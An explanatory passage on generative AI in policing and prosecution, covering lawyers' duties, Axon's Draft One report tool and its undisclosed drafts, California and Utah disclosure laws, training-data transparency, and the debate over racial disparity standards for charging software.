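The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers must understand a tool's limits, protect confidential information, check the output and supervise the staff who use it. Under the association's model rules, prosecutors must also drop charges they know lack probable cause and disclose evidence that helps the defence.

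These duties would cover false statements like those in the Nevada County filings. They help less when a memo's facts and citations are all correct but it makes a Black suspect sound more dangerous than a white one. A careful prosecutor could check every sentence and miss the problem, because it shows up only in a comparison of many memos.

### Can a defendant find out that AI wrote the report?

Defendants can't challenge a tool they don't know about. Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon, uses a version of ChatGPT to turn an officer's body camera audio into a draft report. It doesn't use the video, so its main source is people's speech, including any dialect. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and copies the text into the police report. The draft disappears when the officer closes the window.

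The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated the product in 2025 using public records and Axon's manuals. It found that if a finished report contained biased language, nobody could tell from the records whether the officer or the AI had written it. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not list the reports that had started as AI drafts. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months, but only because each contained a disclosure that staff could search for.

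Axon says it designed Draft One not to save its drafts. One of its managers said the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. Another executive compared Draft One to a word processor, arguing that officers have never had to save every version of a report. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike a draft typed in a word processor, has two authors, the officer and the AI.

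The comparison holds for an officer's own second thoughts, but not for what the software contributed, because the first draft is the best evidence of that. Without saved drafts, a police department also can't compare how the tool described Black and white suspects or check whether officers corrected those descriptions.

California's SB 524, which took effect in January 2026, requires police to disclose when a report was written partly or wholly with AI and to name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the program and which recordings it processed. While the bill was pending, the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that the report-writing program Draft One, as then designed, could not comply. Utah passed a narrower law in 2025 that requires police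 to disclose the use of AI and an officer to confirm that the report is accurate.

These laws cover police reports. A prosecutor's internal charging memo, however, generally stays confidential as a lawyer's work product, so a defendant may never learn that AI drafted it. If prosecutors know of evidence favourable to the defendant that a draft left out, they must still disclose the evidence, but not necessarily the draft.

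Finding out what data a model was trained on is even harder. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing even though the company kept its formula secret, as long as the judges received written warnings about the scores' limits. California's Racial Justice Act gives defendants access to relevant evidence that the state possesses or controls, but the state may not possess or control a vendor's training data. The failed 2026 bill would have made explicit that this right covers evidence in prosecutors' "constructive possession", meaning material they don't hold but have the right to obtain.

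Some laws now require developers to describe their training data in general terms. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary. The AI company xAI challenged the law in court. The EU has required such a summary from developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A summary might show that a model was trained on court opinions, but it is unlikely to say what share of them date from before 1990. It also wouldn't cover a county's decision to fine-tune the model on its own files unless the law treated the county as a developer.

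### The argument over disparity standards

Supporters of disparity standards argue that a rule about intent misses most of the harm that institutions do. This argument is especially strong for software, which can apply the same skew to thousands of cases without anyone intending it. Once a defendant has shown enough evidence of a disparity, the standard also shifts the burden of explanation to the office, which has the records. One draft of a 2025 California bill quoted Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's call to "stare at racial disparity unblinkingly".

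Critics answer that the standard can cause the discrimination it is meant to prevent. The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation argues in *People v. Chhuon* (2026) that the Racial Justice Act's provisions "require discrimination on the basis of race". For example, to avoid a lawsuit over charging 60 Black and 30 white arrestees with felonies, the office with 200 heroin arrests could bring both numbers to 45 by sparing 15 Black people with prior convictions and charging 15 white people without any. Those 30 people would be treated differently from others with the same record because of their race.

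The office could instead stop counting old possession convictions for everyone. That would narrow the gap if such convictions accounted for much of it, and nobody's charge would depend on race. The critics' objection is therefore strongest when a law's only test is the final rates. Under California's Act, it also matters whether the defendants were similar and whether prosecutors had good reasons, which weakens the objection. But part of the objection remains, because the Act bars reasons influenced by systemic bias, and an office can't easily know in advance whether a court will accept prior convictions as a reason. A cautious office might then decide that equal numbers are the safest defence.

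A vendor may likewise be tempted to equalise a model's recommendations by requiring stronger evidence for a felony when the suspect is Black, which would make the software treat people differently by race. A law could instead require vendors to pass tests in which only the suspect's race changes, and critics of racial balancing would have little reason to object. These tests would detect a model that reacted to a name, but they would miss one that had learned to recommend felonies for everyone from Northside.
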